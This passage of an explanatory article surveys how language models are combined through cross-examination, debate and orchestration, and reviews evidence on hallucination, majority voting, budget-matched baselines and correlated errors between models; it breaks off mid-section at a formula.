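# How language models check, cooperate with and direct one another

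## Three ways to make language models work together

In a multi-agent language model system, several language models, or several copies of one, work on the same task and read some of one another's output. People mostly build these systems to reduce errors or to do a job too large for one model to take in at once. There are three main arrangements. One model can cross-examine another about a claim, several can share a job or argue over an answer, or one can plan the work and direct the rest.

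### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers fit it to a very large body of writing so that, given the beginning of a text, it gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, and providers count and bill a model's input and output in tokens. To produce an answer, the software starts from a text called the prompt, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The best-known language models belong to what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task.

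Chance enters when the software picks the token. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, but more often it draws at random after a setting called temperature has adjusted the probabilities. With temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47, 33 and 19. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) covers several other rules, including top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens before the draw. The same prompt can return two different answers because a different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

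Sometimes all the answers are wrong. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and nothing in their wording shows that they are false.

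Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers fit the model to a body of text. The model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spellings, but birthdays follow none. If a person's birthday never appears in the text, the model can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones, but it has still learned very well what a sentence about a birthday looks like.

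They make this precise by comparing writing with the yes-or-no task of deciding whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements on a test set that is half true statements and half random errors. (The "roughly" covers correction terms, which are small when false possibilities far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.) One consequence is that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays after pretraining. The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, so models trained on real text can be expected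 to make more errors.

Developers often use the second stage, post-training, to reduce hallucination, but it can also encourage guessing. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so developers who tune a model to do well on such tests will get a model that guesses. Human ratings also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people whose preferences steer post-training often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones.

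Better tests may not eliminate the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and others that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, and concludes that, if the proof is correct, the practical aim is to manage and disclose the errors. But it also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning their stated confidence roughly tracks how often they are right. So a model can hold usable information that an answer is unreliable even when the answer doesn't show it, and a second round of questions can draw on that information.

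The other limit is the size of the context window, the text, measured in tokens, that a model can process in one call. Apart from what it learned in training, a model can use only what is in this window, which has to hold instructions, documents, earlier messages and the model's own output. Between calls, the model keeps nothing from the exchange unless the surrounding software puts the text back in. In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) had a language model choose among the many specialised models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. The models' descriptions would not all fit into one prompt, so the system filtered the candidates by type of task, ranked the rest by number of downloads and showed the language model only the top few.

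An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The prompt lists the available tools, which might include web search, a file reader and code execution. The model outputs either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, so the model can use the result to choose its next step. An agent asked about a company's revenue can therefore read the company's accounts instead of giving a number from its training, as a plain chat model would.

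### The arrangements applied to one question

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a firm called CorpX as an example of a company whose documents contradict one another. Suppose that CorpX's audited accounts give its revenue for fiscal year 2025 as $412 million, while a slide deck for investors gives $437 million because it counts a full year of a subsidiary that CorpX bought in the autumn. A model that has seen only the slide deck will answer $437 million when asked for that year's revenue.

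In a cross-examination, one model, the examiner, questions the model that made the claim, the examinee, and looks for inconsistencies in its answers. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) built a procedure of this kind in *LM vs LM*. Here the examiner might ask for the previous year's revenue and the growth rate. If the examinee answers $400 million and 3 percent, the examiner has grounds to reject the claim, since 3 percent growth on $400 million makes $412 million. The examiner needs no documents, only the examinee's own statements. But if the examinee gives the growth rate as 9 percent, in line with the slide deck, its answers are consistent and the wrong figure passes.

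Several agents can instead work on the question as equals. They may divide it, with one agent reading the accounts and another the material for investors. They may form a pipeline, a fixed sequence in which each agent receives the output of earlier ones. For example, the first extracts every revenue figure, the second establishes which period and which subsidiaries each figure covers, and the third writes the answer. Or they may all attempt the whole question and then debate it. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which each agent first answers alone. The software then pastes the other agents' answers into each one's context, asks for an updated answer, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. An agent that started from $437 million may read the point about the subsidiary in another agent's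 answer and correct itself, but the agents that had $412 million may also switch to $437 million.

In the third arrangement, one model directs the others. This orchestrator, also called the lead or controller, divides the question, writes assignments for other agents, called workers or often sub-agents, and combines their results. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, splits the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a worker, whom to give a task to, how the agents should communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. For CorpX, the orchestrator might decide to start two searches, send one worker to the accounts and another to the slide deck, and ask each for a figure and the page it appears on. It might then compare the two figures and send a third worker to find out why they differ.

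Each worker has its own context window, so an orchestrator that does not read the documents itself depends entirely on the workers' reports. Suppose the worker with the slide deck summarizes the acquisition but leaves out the $437 million. The orchestrator then has only one figure and no sign of a conflict, even though its workers have between them read both. Zhang and colleagues built their study around this kind of omission.

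Orchestration differs from the other two in who decides the order of steps. In a cross-examination, a pipeline or a debate, a programmer decides in advance which model reads what and when, though the models may settle some details, such as whether to ask another question. An orchestrator decides the order during the task. One arrangement can also contain another, as when an orchestrator assigns one worker to cross-examine another.

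None of this requires more than one model. Cohen and colleagues note that examiner and examinee can be the same model under two different prompts, and Du and colleagues use copies of one model as agents in most of their experiments. One copy receives the question about CorpX, and another receives the finished claim with an instruction to ask whatever would show it to be wrong. The copies will write different things because their contexts differ, but they had the same training and have the same gaps.

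Debate is the oldest of these ideas, though its original purpose was to help humans judge AI systems on questions too hard to judge directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as a question to be tested by experiment in any given setting. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with cross-examination, credited to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. Many more projects followed in 2023. In March, Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT plan a task, choose other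 models to carry out the parts and combine the results. May brought both *LM vs LM* and the multi-agent debate of Du and colleagues, whose agents, unlike those of 2018, have no human judge or opponent to beat and simply revise their answers towards a common one. That summer, two projects cast agents as the staff of a software company. In *ChatDev* (2023), the agents design, code and test software by talking to each other, while in *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) had five roles, from product manager to quality-assurance engineer, pass structured documents from one to the next. Commercial coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code now routinely run several agents in parallel.

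### Counting errors and counting votes

Accuracy, the share of answers or verdicts that are right, is one measure of whether these methods work, but it is a poor way to judge a checker. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about company accounts, of which 70 are true and 30 are false. A checker that accepts every claim is 70 percent accurate, even though it catches none of the 30 false claims.

If an examiner rejects 25 of the 100 claims and 20 of those 25 are false, its accuracy is 85 percent, because it correctly rejected 20 false claims and accepted 65 true ones. Precision is the share of rejected claims that are false, here 20 out of 25, or 80 percent. Recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejects, here 20 out of 30, or 67 percent. An examiner with low precision throws away good answers, and one with low recall lets errors reach the user. Many studies also report the F1 score,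 the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 73 percent here.

Precision and recall depend on which kind of claim the checker is meant to find. Cohen and colleagues measure how well it finds false claims. If we instead measure how well it recognises true ones, the same examiner has a precision of 87 percent (65 out of 75) and a recall of 93 percent (65 out of 70), which sounds much better. Precision also depends on how many of the claims are false. Suppose the examiner checks 1,000 claims, of which only 50 are false, and treats true and false claims just as before. It rejects about 33 false claims and 68 true ones, so its precision in finding false claims drops from 80 to 33 percent. A checker that was precise on a weak model's output can therefore be wrong in most of its rejections when it checks a strong model's.

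Majority vote, the simplest way to combine several answers, takes the most frequent one, even if it has no more than half of the votes. The answers are produced without any communication between runs. If five runs on the CorpX question return 412, 437, 412, 398 and 412, the vote gives $412 million. When all the answers are samples from one model, the method is also called self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022). They assume that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones. The method needs answers that can be compared directly, such as numbers or choices from a list. Using it on essays requires some test of whether two texts agree.

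Majority voting can improve accuracy when voters are usually right and their errors are independent. If three such voters are each right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right just 35 percent of the time, so voting makes things worse. If the three always fail on the same questions, the vote is exactly as accurate as a single voter but uses three times as many tokens.

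A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first or has information the first lacked. Otherwise it repeats the error, and its agreement looks like confirmation. Five copies of a model that have seen only CorpX's slide deck will probably all return the same wrong figure, $437 million. A sixth copy with the audited accounts in its context would return the right figure, but a majority vote would reject it five to one.

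## Testing whether extra models earn their cost

Three agents that debate for two rounds call a language model six times. If the debate gets more questions right than a single call, the gain may come from the exchange of arguments or just from the extra attempts. In the earlier example of three independent voters, a majority vote alone can raise accuracy from 70 to 78 percent, so if a team of three debates and gains the same amount, the discussion may not have helped. The team also writes more reasoning than a single call does, which could explain some of the gain, since a single model often improves when it reasons for longer.

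*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) discusses a study by Choi and others that compared a single run, a debate among five agents, and a majority vote over the answers those agents gave before debating. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, the single run was right 67.0 percent of the time, the debate 71.5 percent and the vote 74.7 percent. The debate gained 4.5 points over a single run but did worse than the vote, which also took less computation because it skipped the debate.

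### The baselines to run first

The first baseline is one ordinary call to the same model. It shows how hard the task is, and its cost is the unit for measuring the cost of everything else.

The second is one longer call, in which the model may use as many reasoning tokens as the whole team. Raising the limit does not always make the model reason for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) raised the limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, but the reasoning it displayed stayed at roughly 350 tokens. They therefore also tried a prompt that told the model to look for ambiguities, write down at least two interpretations and choose one before answering. This helped the Gemini models but generally not the two open models they tested.

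The third baseline is a majority vote over as many samples as can be generated with the number of tokens the team uses. If the output is an essay or a plan, there may be no matching answers to count. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests that the baseline should then be several independent drafts and one further call that reads them all and picks one or merges them. This is already a small team, so a more elaborate one should have to beat it with the same number of tokens.

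All these baselines need the same documents and tools as the team. If the team can run code and the baselines can't, the test measures the value of running code.

A single call to a stronger model is also worth trying. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) tried many arrangements of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and none reached 53 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. One call to the 70B version scored 64.3 percent and used less computation than the largest of those arrangements. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a vote over samples from GPT-5 reliably beat the most sophisticated teams built from the older GPT-4o, with less than half the tokens.

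Exactly equal budgets are hard to arrange, but often unnecessary. We can show that a team adds something if it beats a baseline that used at least as many resources, and that it adds nothing if a baseline that used no more did at least as well. If a five-sample vote loses to a team that uses as many resources as ten samples, we have learned little, because a ten-sample vote might have won. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also asks evaluators to name the resource they are matching before they see the results. It could be reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of samples or the number of tool calls, and no comparison can equalise all of them. For example, a vote and a debate that use the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time, because the vote's samples can run at the same time while each round of the debate has to wait for the previous one.

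### What a debate costs in samples

Suppose K agents debate for T rounds. Each call reads a prompt of p tokens and writes an answer of ℓ tokens, so one independent sample costs p + ℓ. The debate makes KT calls, which cost KT(p + ℓ) before we count anything that the agents read from each other. In every round after the first, each of the K agents also reads the latest answers of the other K − 1, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. If we divide the total by the cost of one sample, we get

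k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(p + ℓ).

Here k is the number of independent samples that would together use as many tokens as the debate, and r is the fraction of one sample's tokens that make up its answer.

If three agents debate for two rounds, with a prompt of 200 tokens and answers of 300, then r = 0.6. The six calls use 500 tokens each, or 3,000 in total. In the second round, each agent also reads the other two agents' answers, which adds 1,800 tokens. The debate therefore uses 4,800 tokens, as many as 9.6 samples. Any claim that the debate improves results should rest on a comparison with a vote over ten samples. A vote over three, one for each agent, would use less than a third as many tokens as the debate.

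The cost rises quickly with more agents and rounds. With the same prompt and answers, five agents in three rounds cost as much as 39 samples, or 60 if each prompt includes every message from all earlier rounds.

These figures count all tokens equally, but providers usually charge more for output than for input. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the debate among three agents costs as much as about seven samples instead of 9.6, because the messages that agents read from each other are input. The formula also leaves out any judge or orchestrator. It is good enough for planning, but once a system is running, it is better to log its actual token use.

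### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed the published tables of nine studies, which report 516 team configurations in total. Five of the studies include both a single greedy call and a baseline that combines several samples. In these five, teams beat the greedy call in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the gain disappeared or became a loss against the sampled baseline. Most of these 53 gains over the greedy call were small, and only 15 were clearly larger than chance variation.

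Across the eight studies with the usual kind of sampled or budget-matched baseline, the teams' accuracy was on average 4.2 percentage points lower than the baseline's. The gap was 5.1 points where the baseline was a set of samples and 1.2 points where the study had matched a resource or set a common ceiling. The teams also scored 3.2 points lower on average than a single greedy call, so many of these designs were poor by either comparison.

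I would not use the mean difference of −0.042 to predict how a new team will do. The audit has one author, is not a systematic review, and covers only nine studies, six of which were themselves sceptical audits of teams. One study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, and without it the mean difference shrinks to −0.029. The results with a matched resource come from only two studies.

The result about baselines probably carries over better. The sampled baseline beat the greedy call in 64 of 72 combinations of study, benchmark and model. Its average advantage was 3.6 points, with each study weighted equally. A team of models that beats one greedy call by three points may therefore have done no better than sampling would.

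Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five copies debated for three rounds and got 56.7 percent right, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples got 58.1 percent with 13,982 tokens. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 points in favour of the debate, so the test rules out a large benefit from debating but doesn't show which method is better. Voting on the agents' first answers would have used 78 percent fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

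Debate also made unanimous mistakes more common. All five agents agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4 percent of questions after the debate, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent samples. This matters more than the small difference in accuracy for anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability.

The model in this experiment is small and has no separate reasoning mode. When prompted to think more, it used slightly fewer tokens than in an ordinary call. The experiment is therefore not a useful test of the second baseline, one longer call.

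### Equal budgets for reasoning

Tran and Kiela did test longer calls, giving single models and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens spent on intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and from the part of MuSiQue that requires four linked facts. A four-fact question might ask for the birthplace of the founder of the company that made a certain director's first film.

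They built five kinds of team. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, a different agent did each step and passed on its output, and a last agent wrote the answer. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge picked one of the answers instead of taking a majority vote. The other three teams were two agents that debated, a set of agents with different roles, and a set that worked on separate subtasks in parallel. This table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the two single-model versions and three of the teams over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

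| Limit on thinking tokens | One call | One call, prompted to think longer | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

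At token limits of 500 or more, a single call has the highest average. The ensemble does worse because it splits the limit among its agents, and it needs 5,000 tokens to come close to what one call achieves with 1,000.

The averages hide large differences between models. On MuSiQue with 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek scored 40.7 percent in one call and 33.4 percent with its best team, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same with one call (33.1 percent) as with debate (32.8 percent). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate scored higher than the ordinary single call at every budget, for example 47.0 percent against 41.9 percent at 5,000 tokens. The prompt for longer thinking raised the single call to 45.5 percent, and its confidence interval overlaps with that of debate. A single call is therefore a good default, although it did not score highest in every case.

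At a limit of 100 tokens, every team except the ensemble averages higher than one ordinary call, with debate eight points ahead. Much of this advantage seems to come from teams exceeding the limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8 percent on FRAMES in one call and 65.4 percent as a sequential team, but the provider's counter recorded 84 thinking tokens for the single call and 281 for the team. Across both datasets, this model's teams used between 219 and 406. The two open models stayed within the limit, and some of their teams still led by a few points. On FRAMES, DeepSeek scored 36.5 percent in one call and 42.7 percent with agents in different roles. Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token results because neither a single call nor a team has room for useful reasoning at that limit.

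Even with higher limits, the systems used different numbers of tokens, because the limit is only a maximum. With 10,000 tokens allowed, Qwen used about 1,300 on a FRAMES question in a single call and about 4,100 in a debate, and the single call was slightly more accurate. The limit also excludes prompts, including the messages that agents read from each other. For the open models, this strengthens the case for a single call, which did as well or better with fewer tokens. The Gemini results are harder to interpret. At the 10,000-token limit, the provider reported 1,687 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, but the visible reasoning came to only about 360.

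### Can messages contain anything new?

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single models to outperform teams. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single model's context and M the messages that the agents in a team pass to each other. The agents produce M from C, possibly with some randomness, so M contains no information about Y that isn't already in C.

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, says that in this situation

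I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

I(Y; C), the mutual information between Y and C, measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes.

The lowest error rate achievable from C is no higher than the lowest achievable from M, because anyone who has C can produce the same messages from it, apply any rule for answering from M, and be wrong exactly as often. The lowest error rate from C can be lower if the messages leave something out, like the $437 million missing from the worker's report in the CorpX example.

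The argument is valid, but it assumes that the messages come only from a context the single model already has. If a worker searches the web or runs a program, its message can contain something that was never in C, and the inequality no longer applies. The same is true of a second model with different training, which may supply a fact that the first one can't. The argument also doesn't cover agents that each have documents the others lack. None of this proves that a team is needed, since we could often give the single model the same tools and documents.

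The other assumption is that the single model uses its context perfectly. Only an ideal reader would reach the lowest achievable error rate, and real models overlook things, especially in long texts. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this and model it by replacing the context C with a degraded version. The theorem does not show that a degraded context contains more information about the answer than a team's messages do, so a team could outperform the single model.

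To test this, they had Qwen reason about MuSiQue questions with 1,000 thinking tokens, damaged the reasoning it wrote, and had it answer from the damaged version. Without damage, one call scored 26.0 percent and the sequential team 22.9. When random words replaced 30 percent of the reasoning, the single call still led, 24.3 to 21.7. At 70 percent, the team led, 22.5 to 20.0. Masking 70 percent of the text also put the team ahead, by about one point. But when they deleted text or inserted up to 30 irrelevant sentences, the single call led even at the highest level of damage. Of these kinds of damage, inserting irrelevant sentences is the most similar to a long, cluttered context. Since the experiment damaged the model's own reasoning and not its source documents, it is at best indirect evidence about long documents.

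I think the argument has another gap because the proof doesn't account for budget. Someone who has C can match the team by first writing out all its messages, but that repeats the team's work and may use as many tokens. The same reasoning would also suggest that thinking before answering is useless, because a model's reasoning comes from its context and adds no information about the answer. Yet in the table above, a single call's score rises from 29.0 to 41.8 percent as its thinking limit rises from 100 to 1,000 tokens. Models benefit from computation that makes information easier to use, and messages between agents could do that too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for agents that all see the same evidence and points out that it does not establish whether debate or voting is better on an equal budget, so we need experiments to find out.

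### Evidence in favour of teams

The clearest evidence for teams at a comparable budget comes from Wunderlich and colleagues, who tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. One call scored 64.3 percent, and the best majority vote scored 68.7. The best debate beat the vote by 1.3 points, scoring 70.0, and a mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7, scoring 71.4. In a mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer, further layers of copies rewrite the answers after reading the previous layer's, and a last copy merges them.

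Each of these scores has a margin of error of about three points, so debate's lead could easily be luck. The mixture's lead is more convincing because similar configurations also did well and the pattern largely recurred on a second benchmark. This study has the only positive average in the audit of nine studies, at +0.020. The audit counts both results as undetermined because the study compares the methods over a common range of costs but doesn't match them question by question.

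The choice of budget also matters here. Wunderlich and colleagues matched estimated running time instead of tokens, which favours debate. A computer can process all the tokens of a prompt together but has to write an answer one token at a time, so reading other agents' messages takes much less time than writing the same number of tokens. With r = 0.6, their best debate, which had four agents and two rounds, uses as many tokens as about 15 samples, while the best vote used ten samples. More samples might not have helped the vote, though, as its accuracy had levelled off at around ten.

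These results are hard to reconcile with the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, in which a two-layer mixture scored 7.2 points lower than voting when both used the same number of tokens. The two experiments differ in model size, number of layers and how they measure cost, so I can't tell which difference explains the discrepancy. Neither used a model trained to reason at length before answering.

Jwalapuram and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare a five-sample vote with six systems that design a team automatically. The vote usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. They did not match budgets, but that doesn't matter where the vote was both cheaper and more accurate. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which some teams of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better than the vote. Those teams cost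 more, so we would need to compare them with a larger vote to know whether the teamwork helped.

On inspection, many of the automatic designs were effectively votes. In one system, agents built on GPT-5 all agreed immediately in more than 90 percent of cases. In another, seven of the 14 final designs just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers.

But they also built a team by hand that did far better. The task was to find, in long tables of share prices, which investor first or last reached a given profit or loss. GPT-5 scored 57.0 percent with a five-sample vote and 96.5 percent with the hand-built team, at a similar cost. In that team, separate agents extracted the prices and did the calculations for each investor, while an ordinary program directed them and picked the final answer. The gain is useful to anyone who needs the task done, but we can't tell how much of it came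 from having several agents, because the vote had no such program. A fairer comparison would be with one GPT-5 agent that can write and run code.

### Running the comparison

The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, date from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro Preview appears only in a test with no limit on thinking, where one call scored 49.1 percent and the sequential team scored 48.9 percent. Anyone building on a newer model should therefore rerun the baselines on questions from the system's intended task.

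Both systems should answer the same questions, because the comparison depends on those that only one of them gets right. In Tran and Kiela's analysis of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 right only when used in a single call and 72 right only when used as a sequential team. If the two were equally good, we would expect about 98 each, and chance would rarely move either count more than 14 from that. The single call was therefore almost certainly better. With 100 questions, the same rates would give about 11 and 6, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

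Trying many designs and reporting the best can also mislead. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 designs, none of which had any real advantage. When the evaluator ignored the cost of the search, the winner falsely appeared to beat the baseline in about a quarter of runs. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing the design on one set of questions, testing it on another, and counting the cost of the search.

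Easy and hard questions are also worth examining separately. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted theirs by how often a single call solved them. Using 15 to 20 times as much computation raised accuracy from 94.4 to 96.6 percent on the easy questions and from 8.4 to 17.4 percent on the hard ones. Most of the extra computation used on easy questions is wasted. In use, nobody knows beforehand which questions are hard, but a system could draw three samples and call in the expensive team only if they disagree. If all three samples make the same mistake, however, the system stops early with a wrong answer.

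## Choosing models that make different mistakes

How much a second model helps depends on error correlation, which is how much more often the models fail on the same questions than they would by chance, given their accuracies. If three models are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, so a majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. With nine such models, a majority would be right 98 percent of the time.

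Now suppose that all three fail together on 15 percent of questions and err independently on the rest. To keep an overall accuracy of 80 percent, each has to be right on 94.1 percent of the remaining questions. A majority is then right on 99.0 percent of those, but they make up only 85 percent of the total, so the vote is right 84.2 percent of the time. Adding more voters of this kind can raise the 99.0 percent but not the 85 percent, so the vote's overall accuracy can't exceed 85 percent.

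Each model has the same accuracy in both cases, so a leaderboard can't tell a buyer which of the two teams is on offer.

### The effective number of voters

Let ρ be the correlation between two models' errors. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two models with the same error rate e, ρ = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e)), where b is the share of questions that both get wrong. In the example, b is 15.3 percent, compared with 4 percent if the models failed independently, so ρ is 0.113/0.16, or about 0.71.

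On any one question, some fraction of the n voters is right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the variance of that fraction for voters with accuracy p as p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Independent voters would have a variance of p(1 − p) divided by their number. The number of independent voters with the same variance as the real team is therefore

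n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The three models in the example are equivalent to 1.24 independent voters. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand such models would be equivalent to only 1.4.

The formula assumes that all voters are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It also matches the variance of the vote, not the accuracy of the majority. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions, and each pair is wrong together on 10 percent. Then ρ is 0.375 and the team is equivalent to 1.7 independent voters. If all three fail together on 8.6 percent of questions and make independent errors on the rest, the majority is wrong on 12.5 percent. But if every failure involves exactly two of the three, the majority is wrong on 30 percent, which is worse than any one model alone. The formula gives a quick warning, but finding out whether a vote helps requires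 counting how often the majority is wrong.

The formula is also limited because it treats answers only as right or wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that when a question has many possible wrong answers, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. A second calculation, which does not assume equal correlations, gave 2.16. Five of the models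 were equivalent to 1.96 independent voters, and adding more similar models could not raise the total above 2.6.

Unanimous agreement was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them, while independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the effective number of independent voters, and asking the models to reason first lowered it to 1.94.

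Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators, because a third of the pairs came from the ones that people disagreed on most. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of annotators gave the same label, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 voters.

Correlation can also change with team size. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) model it as ρ = cN^(−β) for a team of N agents. If β is zero, the correlation stays constant and the team's effective size can never exceed 1/c. If β is between zero and one, each new agent adds something, but less than the one before. They fitted c and β to teams of two, three and five agents, then predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30. The average error was 5.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and at most 12 percent for two other small models, so a small pilot can show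 whether a large team is worth running.

Mixing three model families lowered c from 0.85 to 0.54 on hard multiple-choice questions, raising the ceiling on effective team size from about 1.2 to 1.9 agents. On graduate-level science questions, the ceiling rose from 1.2 to 1.8. These teams debated, and debate can make agents conform. The measure also counts agreement on right answers as redundancy, so a team of nearly perfect models would have an effective size close to one. A higher effective size therefore doesn't guarantee that the mixed team is more accurate.

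### Measuring how alike two models are

The most direct measure of whether two models make different mistakes is how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) calculated this from the published multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, two models that were both wrong agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

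Random choice is a low baseline. Many questions have one wrong option that would tempt anybody, so two models with nothing in common could agree more than a third of the time. The cause hardly matters for a vote, because a wrong option that attracts most of the voters wins.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. Their coefficients also imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 5 points more often than two average models. On HELM, the same difference in accuracy adds about 13.5 points and a shared developer only 2.2. They found a similar effect of accuracy when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, treating the differences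 between model and human ratings as errors.

Some pairs of models were far more alike than their public descriptions suggest. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

This measure shows how similar the wrong answers are, but not how often the two models fail together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both in one score, which they call CAPA:

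κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

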